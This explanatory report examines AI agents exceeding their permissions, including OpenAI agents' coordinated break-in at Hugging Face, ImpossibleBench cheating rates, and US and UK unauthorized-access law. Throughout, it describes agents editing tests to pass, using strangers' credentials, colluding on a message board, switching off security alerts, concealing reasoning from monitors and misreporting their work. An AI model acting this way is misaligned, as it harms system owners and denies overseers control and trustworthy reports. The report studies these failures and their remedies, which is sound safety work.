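The evidence best fits a combination of the two explanations. Persistence and skill would explain how an agent first finds a way into a system it is not allowed to use, and a scorer that checks only the result would then reinforce that behavior. OpenAI's two examples show that this reinforcement did occur in training, so the by-product explanation is at best incomplete for its models. How much each matters is still unknown.

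Jose and Stastny's version with the loopholes closed comes closest to the comparison that could settle this, but closing the loopholes also removed the opportunity to hack. A better test would leave the loopholes open and withhold the reward. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyze their training data. For now, only OpenAI could run such a test on the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because it has closed that model to researchers.

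## Blocked tasks, long budgets and the example of other agents

Agents running on the same model have had the same training, so training can't explain why only some of them overstep. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July 2026 hacking tests, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. Chance probably accounts for some of the difference, but it also seems to have mattered whether an agent's task could be done, how long the agent could keep trying, and what it saw other agents doing.

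### Tasks with no solution

OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as each of the other 700.

A task that nobody has solved may still be possible. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) explain that they don't have a working exploit for every task, because exploits are so hard to write, and that some of the vulnerabilities may not be exploitable. According to Wijk and colleagues, the benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks, or roughly 270 to 360, are impossible. That is more than OpenAI's 198, but the two figures may measure different things. The developers call a task impossible if the named vulnerability can't lead to the flag, but an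 agent may still get the flag through another flaw in the same program. OpenAI did not check which flaw an agent had used, so it may have counted such flags as correct answers.

The agent that started the July message board apparently had such a task, because the faulty code it was supposed to exploit produced output that the rest of the program threw away. Two cases from training in May were similar. The agent that left a note on the package server was missing a protein database file, and the next day another agent needed the same file. The second agent had internet access and tried several ordinary searches. When they failed, it used a stranger's exposed token to search Hugging Face.

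Agents can overstep even when the task is possible. The agent that used a default password to get a flag in ProjectDiscovery's test was apparently just stuck, and many agents in the tests by Cao and colleagues overstepped although they had a permitted way to finish.

### Making a task impossible on purpose

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) studies the effect of impossibility by deliberately making tasks impossible. The researchers started with 349 repairs to real software and 103 shorter programming puzzles, and had a language model alter the automatic tests so that they contradicted the written description. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong result, such as 5 where the description implies 4. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both 4 and 5. For the software repairs, the researchers confirmed that the original correct solution failed the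 altered tests.

The researchers told the models that the description took priority, that they must not modify the tests, and that they should stop and explain if the tests were flawed. A model that did as it was told would fail every time, so the researchers counted every pass as cheating.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off repairs and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the conflicting repairs and o3 on 49%, while GPT-4.1 rarely did. The models cheated much less on the puzzles. GPT-5, for example, cheated on 2.9% of the one-off puzzles.

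The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often models cheated on the puzzles. GPT-5 cheated on as many as 92% of the conflicting puzzles under looser instructions, which still told it not to modify the tests, and on 1% under the strictest. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. Wording had less effect on the repairs, where looser instructions raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

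The harness normally kept each agent working for a fixed number of turns and showed it which tests had failed. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by asking for a person to intervene, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting repairs fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. For the two OpenAI models, then, much of the pressure to cheat came from having no way to give up. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a similar position because they had no user to talk to.

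Models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy repairs than on those of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model has to understand the software before it can cheat, which takes longer when the problem is hard. An agent may also finish the real work of an easy repair quickly and have only the bad test left to deal with. Hard tasks and impossible ones may therefore affect an agent's behavior differently, and OpenAI's 198 unsolved tasks probably include both.

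These percentages are a poor guide to out-of-scope access. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing the tests, which is a minor form of out-of-scope access because the agent was able to change those files but had been told not to. The OpenAI models used a wider range of methods, such as writing code that recognized a particular test and returned the expected answer, which is dishonest but not out-of-scope access, since the agent was allowed to write code. No agent in the study had to enter anyone else's system, and newer models have since replaced all of those tested. Anthropic's 2026 tests on altered computers are more relevant because the bait included credentials.

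### More steps, more chances

OpenAI gave some of the agents in its July tests far larger reasoning budgets than its products allow. It found that agents set to a higher reasoning effort were more likely to take part in the message board.

Some increase would occur even if a longer run did nothing to an agent's judgment. Suppose that at each step, an agent has the same small chance p of trying something outside its permissions. It stays within them at one step with probability 1 − p, and at all of n steps with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that it oversteps at least once is therefore

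1 − (1 − p)^n

If the agent repairing the invoicing program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of overstepping at each step, the result depends almost entirely on how long it runs:

| Steps | Chance of overstepping at least once |
|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% |
| 500 | 39.4% |
| 2,000 | 86.5% |

This is also one reason impossible tasks are so risky. An agent that can repair the program may finish in 50 steps, while an agent whose tests can never pass may continue until its budget runs out at 2,000. Blocking the task would then make overstepping nearly 18 times as likely, even though the agent was no more inclined to overstep at any given step. Longer runs could explain part of the link between unsolved tasks and the message board, because an agent that solves its task stops and has no more opportunities to overstep.

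The formula assumes the steps are independent and p stays the same, but neither is true of real agents. When Zhong and colleagues allowed several submissions instead of one, average cheating on the conflicting repairs rose only from 33% to 38%. Ten independent chances of 33% each would have given 98%. A model facing the same broken test apparently tends to do the same thing again, so most models that are going to cheat do it early.

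The chance that an agent goes out of bounds at any given step can also rise during a run. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up on a task and often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as time went on. Agents run out of legitimate approaches, and one successful break-in provides the means for others. A developer could check for this by comparing runs with different step budgets. If 10% of agents go out of bounds within 500 steps, about 34% would do so within 2,000 if the chance per step stayed constant. A much higher figure would suggest that long runs change the agent's behavior as well as giving it more opportunities. OpenAI's comparison can't settle this, because it groups agents by reasoning effort rather than by number of steps.

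Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no difference in overstepping between low and high reasoning effort. All their tasks had an authorized solution, so an agent that reasoned more did not necessarily keep working for days. This suggests that the number of opportunities to overstep matters more than the amount of reasoning, though the two studies differ in too many ways to prove it.

Cutting time budgets would also prevent some legitimate solutions. Wang and colleagues gave two models up to six hours per ExploitGym task. Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, but Mythos Preview was still finding legitimate solutions well past the second hour.

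### Following the other agents

In an example of peer influence, over 90% of 533 agents on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that about 20% were participating before one agent confirmed that it could read files from Hugging Face's servers, and that participation then rose rapidly.

However, these 533 were an unusual group. To be on the board for at least four hours before the attack, an agent had to search the package server for help it wasn't supposed to have, find the board, and still be running days into the test. These conditions favored agents with impossible tasks and large budgets, many of which were already trying to cheat. An agent that looked at the board, disapproved and went back to its task could easily have been left out of the group.

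The share is quite different when measured against other groups of agents. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the board during the period joined the attack, or 58%. That figure probably understates willingness to join, since some of the 1,200 had stopped running before the attack began. The 700 were at most a few percent of all the agents OpenAI launched, but the great majority of those agents never saw the board. These percentages don't measure how many agents would have attacked Hugging Face on their own.

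Agents on the board also influenced one another. They shared working methods and stolen credentials, which let newcomers do things they might never have managed alone. They gave one another assignments, which a quarter of the 100 agents in the investigators' sample mentioned as a motive for joining. They also set an example, which the agent that wrote "peers doing it" gave as one of its reasons for continuing. The rise from 20% to over 90% came just after a method started working, so it may have been caused more by the new opportunity than by the example.

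A different project on the board gives better evidence that the messages themselves changed behavior. Agents wanted to find out whether the test would load an easier target if the original one went down. An agent that tried this would probably lose its own target for good, so the main organizer appointed recruiters to look for agents with little budget left. One agent agreed, reasoning that "We should obey collective", and then tried to put the experiment off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that the scorer would reject its flag anyway and that the result would help hundreds of others. The first agent wrote that its gut was against it, but apparently decided to go ahead. The investigators could not confirm that it did. An agent trying only to pass its own test would have had little reason to agree.

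Training may explain some of this deference. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents, and Wijk and colleagues note that agents may have taken requests on the board for instructions. If so, they treated a stranger's request as an order, though the stranger had no authority to give one.

The first steps didn't depend on other agents, though. The agent that founded the main board was already looking for a way to exploit the package server and did not know a smaller board existed. A cleaner test would give many agents the same impossible task, then show some a board discussing an attack, some a board about permitted work, and some no board. If the first group also received no usable exploit or credential, any difference would come from the other agents' example and requests.

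### Why the causes can't simply be divided up

Models respond differently to the same obstacle. When Wang and colleagues gave seven models two hours for each ExploitGym task, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they judged the vulnerability impossible to exploit. Other models kept going, and they got many of their flags by exploiting a flaw other than the one named in the task.

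| Model | Average time per task | Flags captured | Flags obtained by another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 minutes | 9 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 minutes | 18 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67 minutes | 36 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 104 minutes | 65 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70 minutes | 210 | 90 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 102 minutes | 226 | 69 |

The seventh model, GLM-5.1, captured 11 flags, 7 of them through a flaw other than the intended one. More often, the agent came across an easier flaw near the intended one. Less often, it decided that the named vulnerability was useless and searched the program for new ones. Using a different flaw in the assigned target is within scope, but an agent that looks for another way in could go out of scope if the target had no other flaws.

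Stopping early isn't proof of good judgment either. Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks properly than the older Opus 4.6, so it may have given up on some it could have solved. Opus 4.7 also attacked a real company in Anthropic's misconfigured tests when it had trouble reaching the simulated one.

One model's behavior can vary just as widely with its circumstances. GPT-5's cheating rate on the same set of puzzles ranged from 1% to 92% depending on its instructions. OpenAI found that its production harness and system prompt could cut attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

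Training can also change how strongly a circumstance affects a model. Zhong and colleagues found that models generally cheated more when the harness gave them more tools. They suspect this is because developers mostly train models in such harnesses.

To separate the two causes, a developer could take checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training, and give each one solvable and unsolvable versions of the same tasks. Suppose the share of runs with out-of-scope access came out like this (the numbers are invented):

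| | Solvable tasks | Unsolvable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 1% | 4% |
| Late checkpoint | 2% | 30% |

Training and circumstances both matter, since the two rows differ and so do the two columns. Blocking the task adds 3 percentage points early in training and 28 later on. The 25-point difference is the interaction between the two causes, so there is no meaningful way to say what fraction of the 30% was due to training.

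Every run in the experiment should have the same budget and harness, and no contact with other agents. A late checkpoint may overstep more just because it is better at breaking in, so the researchers should leave an opening that even the early checkpoint could use, such as a password in a nearby file. Even then, the comparison would show the combined effect of everything the model had learned between the two checkpoints. Tracing the effect to rewards for out-of-scope access would require a second training run without those rewards.

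Parts of this experiment have been done. *ImpossibleBench* supplies matched solvable and unsolvable tasks, but Zhong and colleagues ran them on finished models. OpenAI found that probing rose during one training run, particularly when tools or internet access were missing, as would happen if training increased probing more on broken tasks than on working ones. But OpenAI reports only one overall rate for the run, so readers can't check whether the increases differed. OpenAI could run the full experiment on its own checkpoints, and outside researchers could run a smaller version on a model they train themselves.

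An interaction would also be relevant to OpenAI's description of the Hugging Face attack as an outlier that required impossible tasks, long persistence and messages from peers to coincide. That combination may well have been rare, but none of the three conditions was rare on its own. Broken tasks still turn up in OpenAI's training, the company wants persistence, and Wijk and colleagues mention reports of unauthorized message boards set up by other companies' agents.

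## What makes agents stay within their permissions

Developers can address each cause of out-of-scope access. Clearer instructions help an agent that doesn't know its limits, and narrower privileges remove some opportunities to exceed them. Repairing a broken task removes a reason to look for such opportunities, and training can change what the agent does when it finds one. All of these remedies make the agent somewhat less useful, usually because it stops when it could have continued.

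### Instructions and the harness

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks out-of-scope infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall by more than 99% when OpenAI used the harness and system prompt from its products instead of the lightweight prompts it gives research models. OpenAI names the ChatGPT harness in one place and the harness of Codex, its coding agent, in another, so it may be describing one experiment or two. It calls the Codex experiments preliminary.

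OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the result doesn't show which change worked. The Codex prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds, but a harness also affects which tools an agent has and how long it keeps going. OpenAI also doesn't report how many tasks the agents still solved, so they may have attacked infrastructure less because they were giving up on hacking altogether. Even a hundredfold cut might not have been enough in July, because it would have left about seven of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, and it took only one agent to find the exposed credentials and post them for the others.

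Two experiments in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of instructions. In one, AISI's simulated supply-chain test, Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs when the stated scope didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, a thirtyfold drop. AISI's study later that month found a considerably higher rate for Astra, so the size of the drop may depend on the set-up. An explicit ban removes one justification for going out of scope. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra sometimes recognized an action as out of scope but went ahead because nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

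In the other experiment, OpenAI gave agents office and browser tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, which requires the model to get the user's approval before certain actions, such as making a purchase.

| Model | All unintended outcomes, without the policy | With it | Unauthorized transactions, without the policy | With it |
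|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy cut unintended outcomes by more than half for the three older models. It made little difference for Astra, perhaps because OpenAI had trained Astra to follow the policy and to be careful with consequential actions. The unintended outcomes were mostly cases of agents acting without asking. Attempts to get around a restriction were rare in every version of the test, at 0.4% or less, so the test is weak evidence about whether a written policy would stop an agent from breaking into a system.

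Other evidence shows that instructions don't always work. In AISI's July test on the live internet, agents exceeded their permissions even though the prompt named several systems as out of scope. In *ImpossibleBench*, strict wording nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on puzzles but had much less effect on software repairs. Agents can also misinterpret instructions. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), an agent told not to send workplace chat messages took this as permission to switch off alerts to OpenAI's security team.

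Clear limits also require work from the user, who has to think of them in advance and then answer the agent's questions. Limits that are too broad rule out useful steps. For instance, an engineer who forbids all internet access also stops the agent from reading the documentation for the software it is repairing.

### Narrower privileges

An agent that inherits an engineer's whole account can misuse everything in it. The system can instead issue a credential for one task that covers only what the task needs and expires when the task ends. The invoicing agent might get a password that opens only the test database and expires after two hours. If someone left that password in a shared folder, an agent that found it the next day couldn't use it. An agent could not have deleted PocketOS's database with a token that really was limited to web domains.

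Giving each agent its own credential also limits how far one mistake spreads. OpenAI's agents shared a single credential for the package server, and any of them could use it to leave files for the others.

These measures work whatever the agent believes about its permissions, as long as the system enforces them properly. They don't help when an agent finds a flaw or uses a credential that somebody else issued. After OpenAI withdrew the shared credential and rebuilt the package server, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the server failed around midday on July 6. About 35 hours later, an agent got through using another flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the new message board didn't depend on the old credential either, because the server let agents create directories without a credential.

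Agents then found the exposed Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI could only have blocked its agents from reaching the services where those credentials worked. It could not have limited the credentials' permissions or made them expire, because they belonged to people outside the company.

OpenAI's later changes therefore go beyond credentials. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, so that a single flaw should not be enough for an agent to get out. Agents in these environments may get material from the internet only through a cached service. In November, OpenAI said that the environments where it trains its most advanced models have no live internet connection.

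The September 20 training run showed that gaps could remain after this work had begun. The agent got out through a flaw in how OpenAI had configured the system that looks up internet addresses. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI says it then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

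That halt is one drawback of relying on isolation. OpenAI also says that its work after the Hugging Face incident took substantial engineering effort and delayed its research. Isolation affects users more directly, because an agent with no access to a company's code or messages can't do much of the work the company wants. OpenAI gives a model more access to the internet, Slack, code and internal systems once its staff start using it, and then relies more on the model's training and on monitoring.

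Narrow privileges can even lead agents to overstep, because whoever sets them has to predict what a task will need and will sometimes leave something out. Anthropic saw Mythos Preview try to get around restrictions most often when it lacked the access its task required. A developer who narrows an agent's privileges should therefore give it an easy way to ask for more.

People or other models can also review risky actions before they take effect, which stops some unauthorized ones but delays permitted work and sometimes blocks it.

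### Repairing tasks and rewarding an honest report

Removing the ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had solved would probably have kept many agents off the July message board. But developers often can't tell an impossible task from a very hard one. When OpenAI later ran GPT-6 Astra on a selection of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, the model solved them legitimately in 1.3% of attempts. Removing every unsolved task would make the test safer, but developers could no longer use it to detect the first model able to solve one of those tasks.

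Repair is even harder outside tests, because nobody can promise that a company's servers will be running whenever an agent needs them. An agent therefore has to be able to stop and report the problem.

*ImpossibleBench* still provides the strongest experimental evidence for giving agents the option to stop and ask for a person. This option sharply reduced cheating by two OpenAI models but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. It helps only if the model is inclined to use it, and training that rewards only finished tasks makes the model less inclined to do so.

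In August, OpenAI said it was expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The formula from the invoicing example shows what this could change if the tax server is again down and one of sixteen attempts passes by using the finance manager's password. Five of the fifteen failures end with a report that the server is down.

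| What earns a reward of 1 | Each honest report | The out-of-scope success | Each other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the tests | −0.26 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| Passing the tests or reporting honestly | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Reporting honestly, with the out-of-scope success caught | +1.48 | −0.67 | −0.67 |

The middle row is the most useful because it assumes that the grader misses the break-in. Training still strengthens the break-in, but only a third as much as before, and it now strengthens each of the five reports by the same amount. Unlike canceling the reward for a detected hack, rewarding the reports also teaches the agent what to do instead of breaking in.

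Rewarding an agent for reporting broken tasks can teach it to give up on sound ones. Suppose eight of sixteen attempts solve a sound task, and four of the failures wrongly claim that it is broken. If the grader accepts these claims, each one gets +0.58, the same as a real solution. To prevent this, the developer has to know which tasks are broken, but a developer who knew that would usually have repaired them. One solution is to break some tasks on purpose, as *ImpossibleBench* does, and reward reports only on those.

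OpenAI doesn't report the effect of its new graders separately. It describes a simple test in which a task calls for a web search but the search tool is missing. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem in its final message ten times as often as Astra, according to OpenAI. That is a real improvement in reporting, but the test doesn't measure whether the agent would have used a forbidden tool to search.

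### Training for restraint

OpenAI also announced in August that it was developing training environments in which agents must keep to their original task and permissions even when they encounter exposed credentials, new tools or persuasive peers. Other environments would teach them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. Anthropic had already changed Mythos Preview's training several times after incidents in its own offices.

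OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, eight days after its announcement. The company says it had already begun to include many of these methods in its next models, so Astra probably received some of the new training but is not a test of the whole plan. The system card compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack. The first three results below are for maximum reasoning effort.

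| What the agent did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Retried or got around an action that an automated reviewer had refused | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or an access error | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted service outside its target during very hard ExploitGym tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a simulated message board | 52% | 0% |

OpenAI wrote the tests in the first two rows after training Astra, so it can't have trained the model on them. It designed the planted-service test after the Hugging Face incident and says it didn't build training environments to match, although its training does penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks. The results are therefore better evidence of a general change than results from tests that resembled the training. However, the two models differ in much more than this training, and the planted-service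 test covers only two services.

OpenAI wants the model to respect the barrier in all of these access-error cases. In real work, though, some access errors are malfunctions, and an agent that always stopped at them would sometimes leave a permitted job unfinished.

Astra's record is more mixed in ordinary coding. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff and had Astra and Sol continue them with simulated tools. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) for behavior that a reasonable user would strongly object to, compared with 73 of Sol's (0.135%). But the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials. In one serious case, Astra was asked to investigate duplicate notifications and took a secret token from a running service's settings, then used it to read Slack messages as that service. Opus 4.6 had used a colleague's GitHub token in a similar way months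 earlier.

The comparison may make Astra look better than it is, because the monitor relied on the models' chains of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating information there. In 9.6% of these runs, Astra also mentioned that it might be in a test, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task where either model had mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so the models' stated suspicion of being tested doesn't explain the difference.

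Anthropic's newer models have improved in a similar way without becoming reliable, as its simulated test of Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 showed.

A later version of a model can also be less restrained than an earlier one. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but the Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that the company had shelved it after internal tests. According to Mint, the model sometimes continued with a task without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorization.

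The same model had become better at finishing difficult work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it showed less "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain describing the difficulty as a trade-off. An agent that pushes through more obstacles will also push through some it should respect, unless it can tell which ones those are. Neither Jain's remarks nor the press accounts include rates, so outsiders can't tell how much less restrained the model became or how much more work it completed.

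OpenAI plans to investigate what caused the regression. Outside researchers may also be able to check the company's training more closely than before. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Transluce, another evaluator, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

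## Whether the acts meet the definition of unauthorized access

An agent can go beyond its permissions without violating a computer-crime law, because "without authorization" is a legal term that doesn't cover every case of out-of-scope access. If the agent repairing the invoicing program rewrites the tests instead, the engineer has good reason to be angry, but the agent hasn't broken into a computer.

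To assess the conduct, we need to know whether there was access, whether anyone entitled to allow it had done so, and what resulted. A conviction would also require a guilty state of mind and a person or company that can be held responsible for the act, but those questions can be examined separately.

### What the laws prohibit

The main American law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030. Subsection (a)(2) covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information from any "protected computer". According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), that term covers at least every computer that connects to the internet. Subsection (a)(5) covers damage, which the law defines as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information.

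Section 1 of Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* covers unauthorized access, and section 3 covers unauthorized acts that threaten to impair a computer or its data. Many other countries base their offences on Article 2 of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime.

| Provision | Act | Lack of authorization | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA (a)(2) | Accessing a computer | The access is without authorization or exceeds it | Obtaining information |
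| CFAA (a)(5)(A) | Sending a program, information, code or command | The damage is without authorization | Damage |
| CFAA (a)(5)(B) and (C) | Accessing a computer | The access is without authorization | Damage, and for (C) also financial loss |
| UK section 1 | Making a computer perform any function in order to secure access to a program or data | The access is unauthorized | None |
| UK section 3 | Any act in relation to a computer | The act is unauthorized | None, if the person intends impairment or is reckless about it |
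| Budapest Convention, Article 2 | Accessing all or part of a computer system | The access is "without right" | None |

The British section 1 offence does not require successful access. *Computer Misuse Act*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guide for prosecutors in England and Wales, explains that it is enough to make a computer, even one's own, do something with the intention of getting in. The American offence under (a)(2) requires the intruder to obtain information, although the CFAA also punishes attempts.

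The definition of access is broader in Britain as well. Under section 17 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person secures access to data by altering, erasing, copying, moving or using it, or by having the computer output it. The access is unauthorized if the person isn't entitled to control "access of the kind in question" and has no consent from anyone who is. Section 17 does not mention passwords or any other barrier.

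Countries that sign the Budapest Convention may limit the offence to cases where the intruder got past a security measure, meant to obtain data, or had some other dishonest intent. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* adds that access is not criminal if the owner has authorized it, for example to test the system, or if the system is open to the public. Merely sending a file or an email to a computer does not count as access.

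### A closed gate or a broken rule

Most of the debate in the United States has been about whether access is unauthorized only when someone gets past a technical barrier, or also when someone breaks a rule or contract. Agents often break rules where there is no barrier, so whether their access counts as unauthorized often depends on the answer.

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his own valid login to look up a license plate in a police database for money, which his department's policy forbade. A jury convicted him under (a)(2), but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed 6–3. The majority held that people exceed authorized access when they obtain information from areas of a computer that are off limits to them, such as certain files, folders or databases. Van Buren's login gave him access to the database, so his reason for using it made no difference.

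Under the Court's "gates-up-or-down inquiry", a person either can or cannot enter a system, and either can or cannot enter a particular area within it. Suppose an employee may open Folder Y but not Folder X. Taking information from Folder Y does not violate the CFAA, even if the employee does it for a forbidden purpose. Taking information from Folder X does, even if the personnel office would have provided a paper copy. The majority worried that if every breach of a computer-use policy were a crime, millions of people who read the news at work would be criminals.

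In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technical limits can close a gate or whether contracts and policies can too. Its next footnote leans toward technical limits by linking authorization to authentication, the check on whether a user's credentials allow them past the gate. Kerr (2021), a law professor who had urged the Court to adopt a technical test, writes in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren* that the open question puzzled him at first, since the Court had just decided that breaking a workplace policy did not make Van Buren a criminal. He thinks the most likely explanation is that judges still have to work out which obstacles are real barriers and which are only "speed bumps", and he favors authentication as the dividing line. *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* also finds it uncertain whether a warning letter or a website's terms of service can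 close a gate, but suggests that the Court's reasoning points to a narrow reading.

An authentication test needs care with found tokens, because an agent using a stranger's token has technically passed authentication like anyone else. Guinchard (2022) makes a related point about security research, where technical and legal ideas of authorization do not match. The better reading is that the test authorizes only the account holder and people acting for them. Wu, in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, quotes an earlier article in which Kerr says that granting an account "confers rights on the account holder and her agents". This reading also fits Van Buren's case, since he was using his own login.

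In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court for the western states considered whether Power Ventures, a rival social network, could access Facebook with logins that users had voluntarily shared. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site, Power Ventures continued after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop, and the court held that this later access was unauthorized. Wu notes that the company needed permission both from the users, who controlled their own data, and from Facebook, which stored it.

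In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a data company collected profiles that LinkedIn showed to anyone on the web. LinkedIn had sent a letter telling the company to stop, but the court concluded, in a preliminary ruling, that the CFAA probably did not apply because anyone could view the pages. A letter did make the difference in *Power Ventures*, where access required a login. That case is older than *Van Buren*, however, and the Supreme Court has not said whether a letter is enough to end the authorization of someone whose login still works.

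### A program used for something else

An agent that exploits a flaw may get into a computer without encountering a login. The closest precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student who released a self-copying program onto the early internet in 1988. The program entered computers partly by exploiting flaws in two ordinary services, one for handling mail and one for looking up information about users.

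Morris argued that he had at most exceeded his authorized access, because he had accounts at several universities and the mail and user-lookup services he exploited accepted requests from other computers. The court disagreed because he had used holes in those services to enter computers where he had no account, and had not used the services to send mail, look anybody up, or do anything else related to their intended function. A service that accepts requests from strangers therefore doesn't authorize them to take over the computer running it.

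The program also copied itself much faster than Morris had expected, and many computers stopped working. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) cites the case because the program spread through university, government and military networks and did its damage without further direction from him. The court treated the program's entries as access even though Morris didn't pick out each computer. The comparison with agents is limited, since Morris had written his program to enter other people's computers.

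### How British courts treat an employee's limits

British law has no gate test, but vague limits can still prevent a conviction. The Crown Prosecution Service's guide discusses *Allison*, in which an employee was entitled to use certain client accounts. She obtained other data that she knew she was not authorized to access, and passed it to people who forged credit cards. The House of Lords held that this was unauthorized access, but said that an employee is guilty only if the employer has clearly defined the limits of their authority. Prosecutors therefore look at the employment contract, spoken advice and office practice.

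An earlier case, *Bignell*, closely resembles *Van Buren*. Two police officers asked a computer operator for information from the national police computer, for private reasons unknown to the operator. The court found no unauthorized access, and the House of Lords later agreed with the result. On one view of the facts, the operator had stayed within his authority by answering a proper request. It is therefore unclear whether access would be unauthorized if a British officer, like Van Buren, ran the search himself despite being trained not to.

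If the payroll folder on the invoicing server has a password and the agent gets around it, the access looks unauthorized in both the United States and Britain. If an administrator forgot to lock the folder, an American court would first have to decide whether a company rule alone can make the access unauthorized. A British court could skip that question and consider whether the payroll department had consented, provided that the limits on access were clear.

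### Four cases compared

Three facts matter for each of the four routes: who owned the system, what the owner had allowed, and whether the agent got past a barrier.

| Case | Owner | What the owner had allowed | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open files: the chess game | Palisade | Running commands and looking around, with no rule about the game's files | None |
| Management interface: o1-preview's capture-the-flag test | OpenAI | Attacking the software in one container | None on the interface |
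| Credential: a stranger's token used to search Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which let the account holder control the account | Whatever any visitor may do | A login, which the agent passed with the stranger's token |
| Broken barrier: the July break-in | Hugging Face | Uploading datasets for automatic processing | Limits in the processing software, which agents passed by exploiting flaws |

The chess case is the weakest example of unauthorized access. Palisade gave the agent a command line on the machine, so under American law its access was authorized. The agent's actions were also aimed mainly at changing a file, whereas (a)(2) requires obtaining information. Changing the stored position might count as damage, since it impairs the integrity of data, but Palisade had left the file editable, expecting some agents to change it.

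In Britain, changing a file is a kind of access, and consent to read a file does not necessarily include consent to change it. But Palisade hadn't set any limit on editing, so it would be hard to show that the agent's edit was unauthorized. The result might be different on a tournament server whose rules let players change the board only by submitting moves. If a player's account could still edit the file, a British court could find the edit unauthorized because of the rule. An American court would have to decide whether a written rule can limit access without a technical barrier, a question that *Van Buren* left open.

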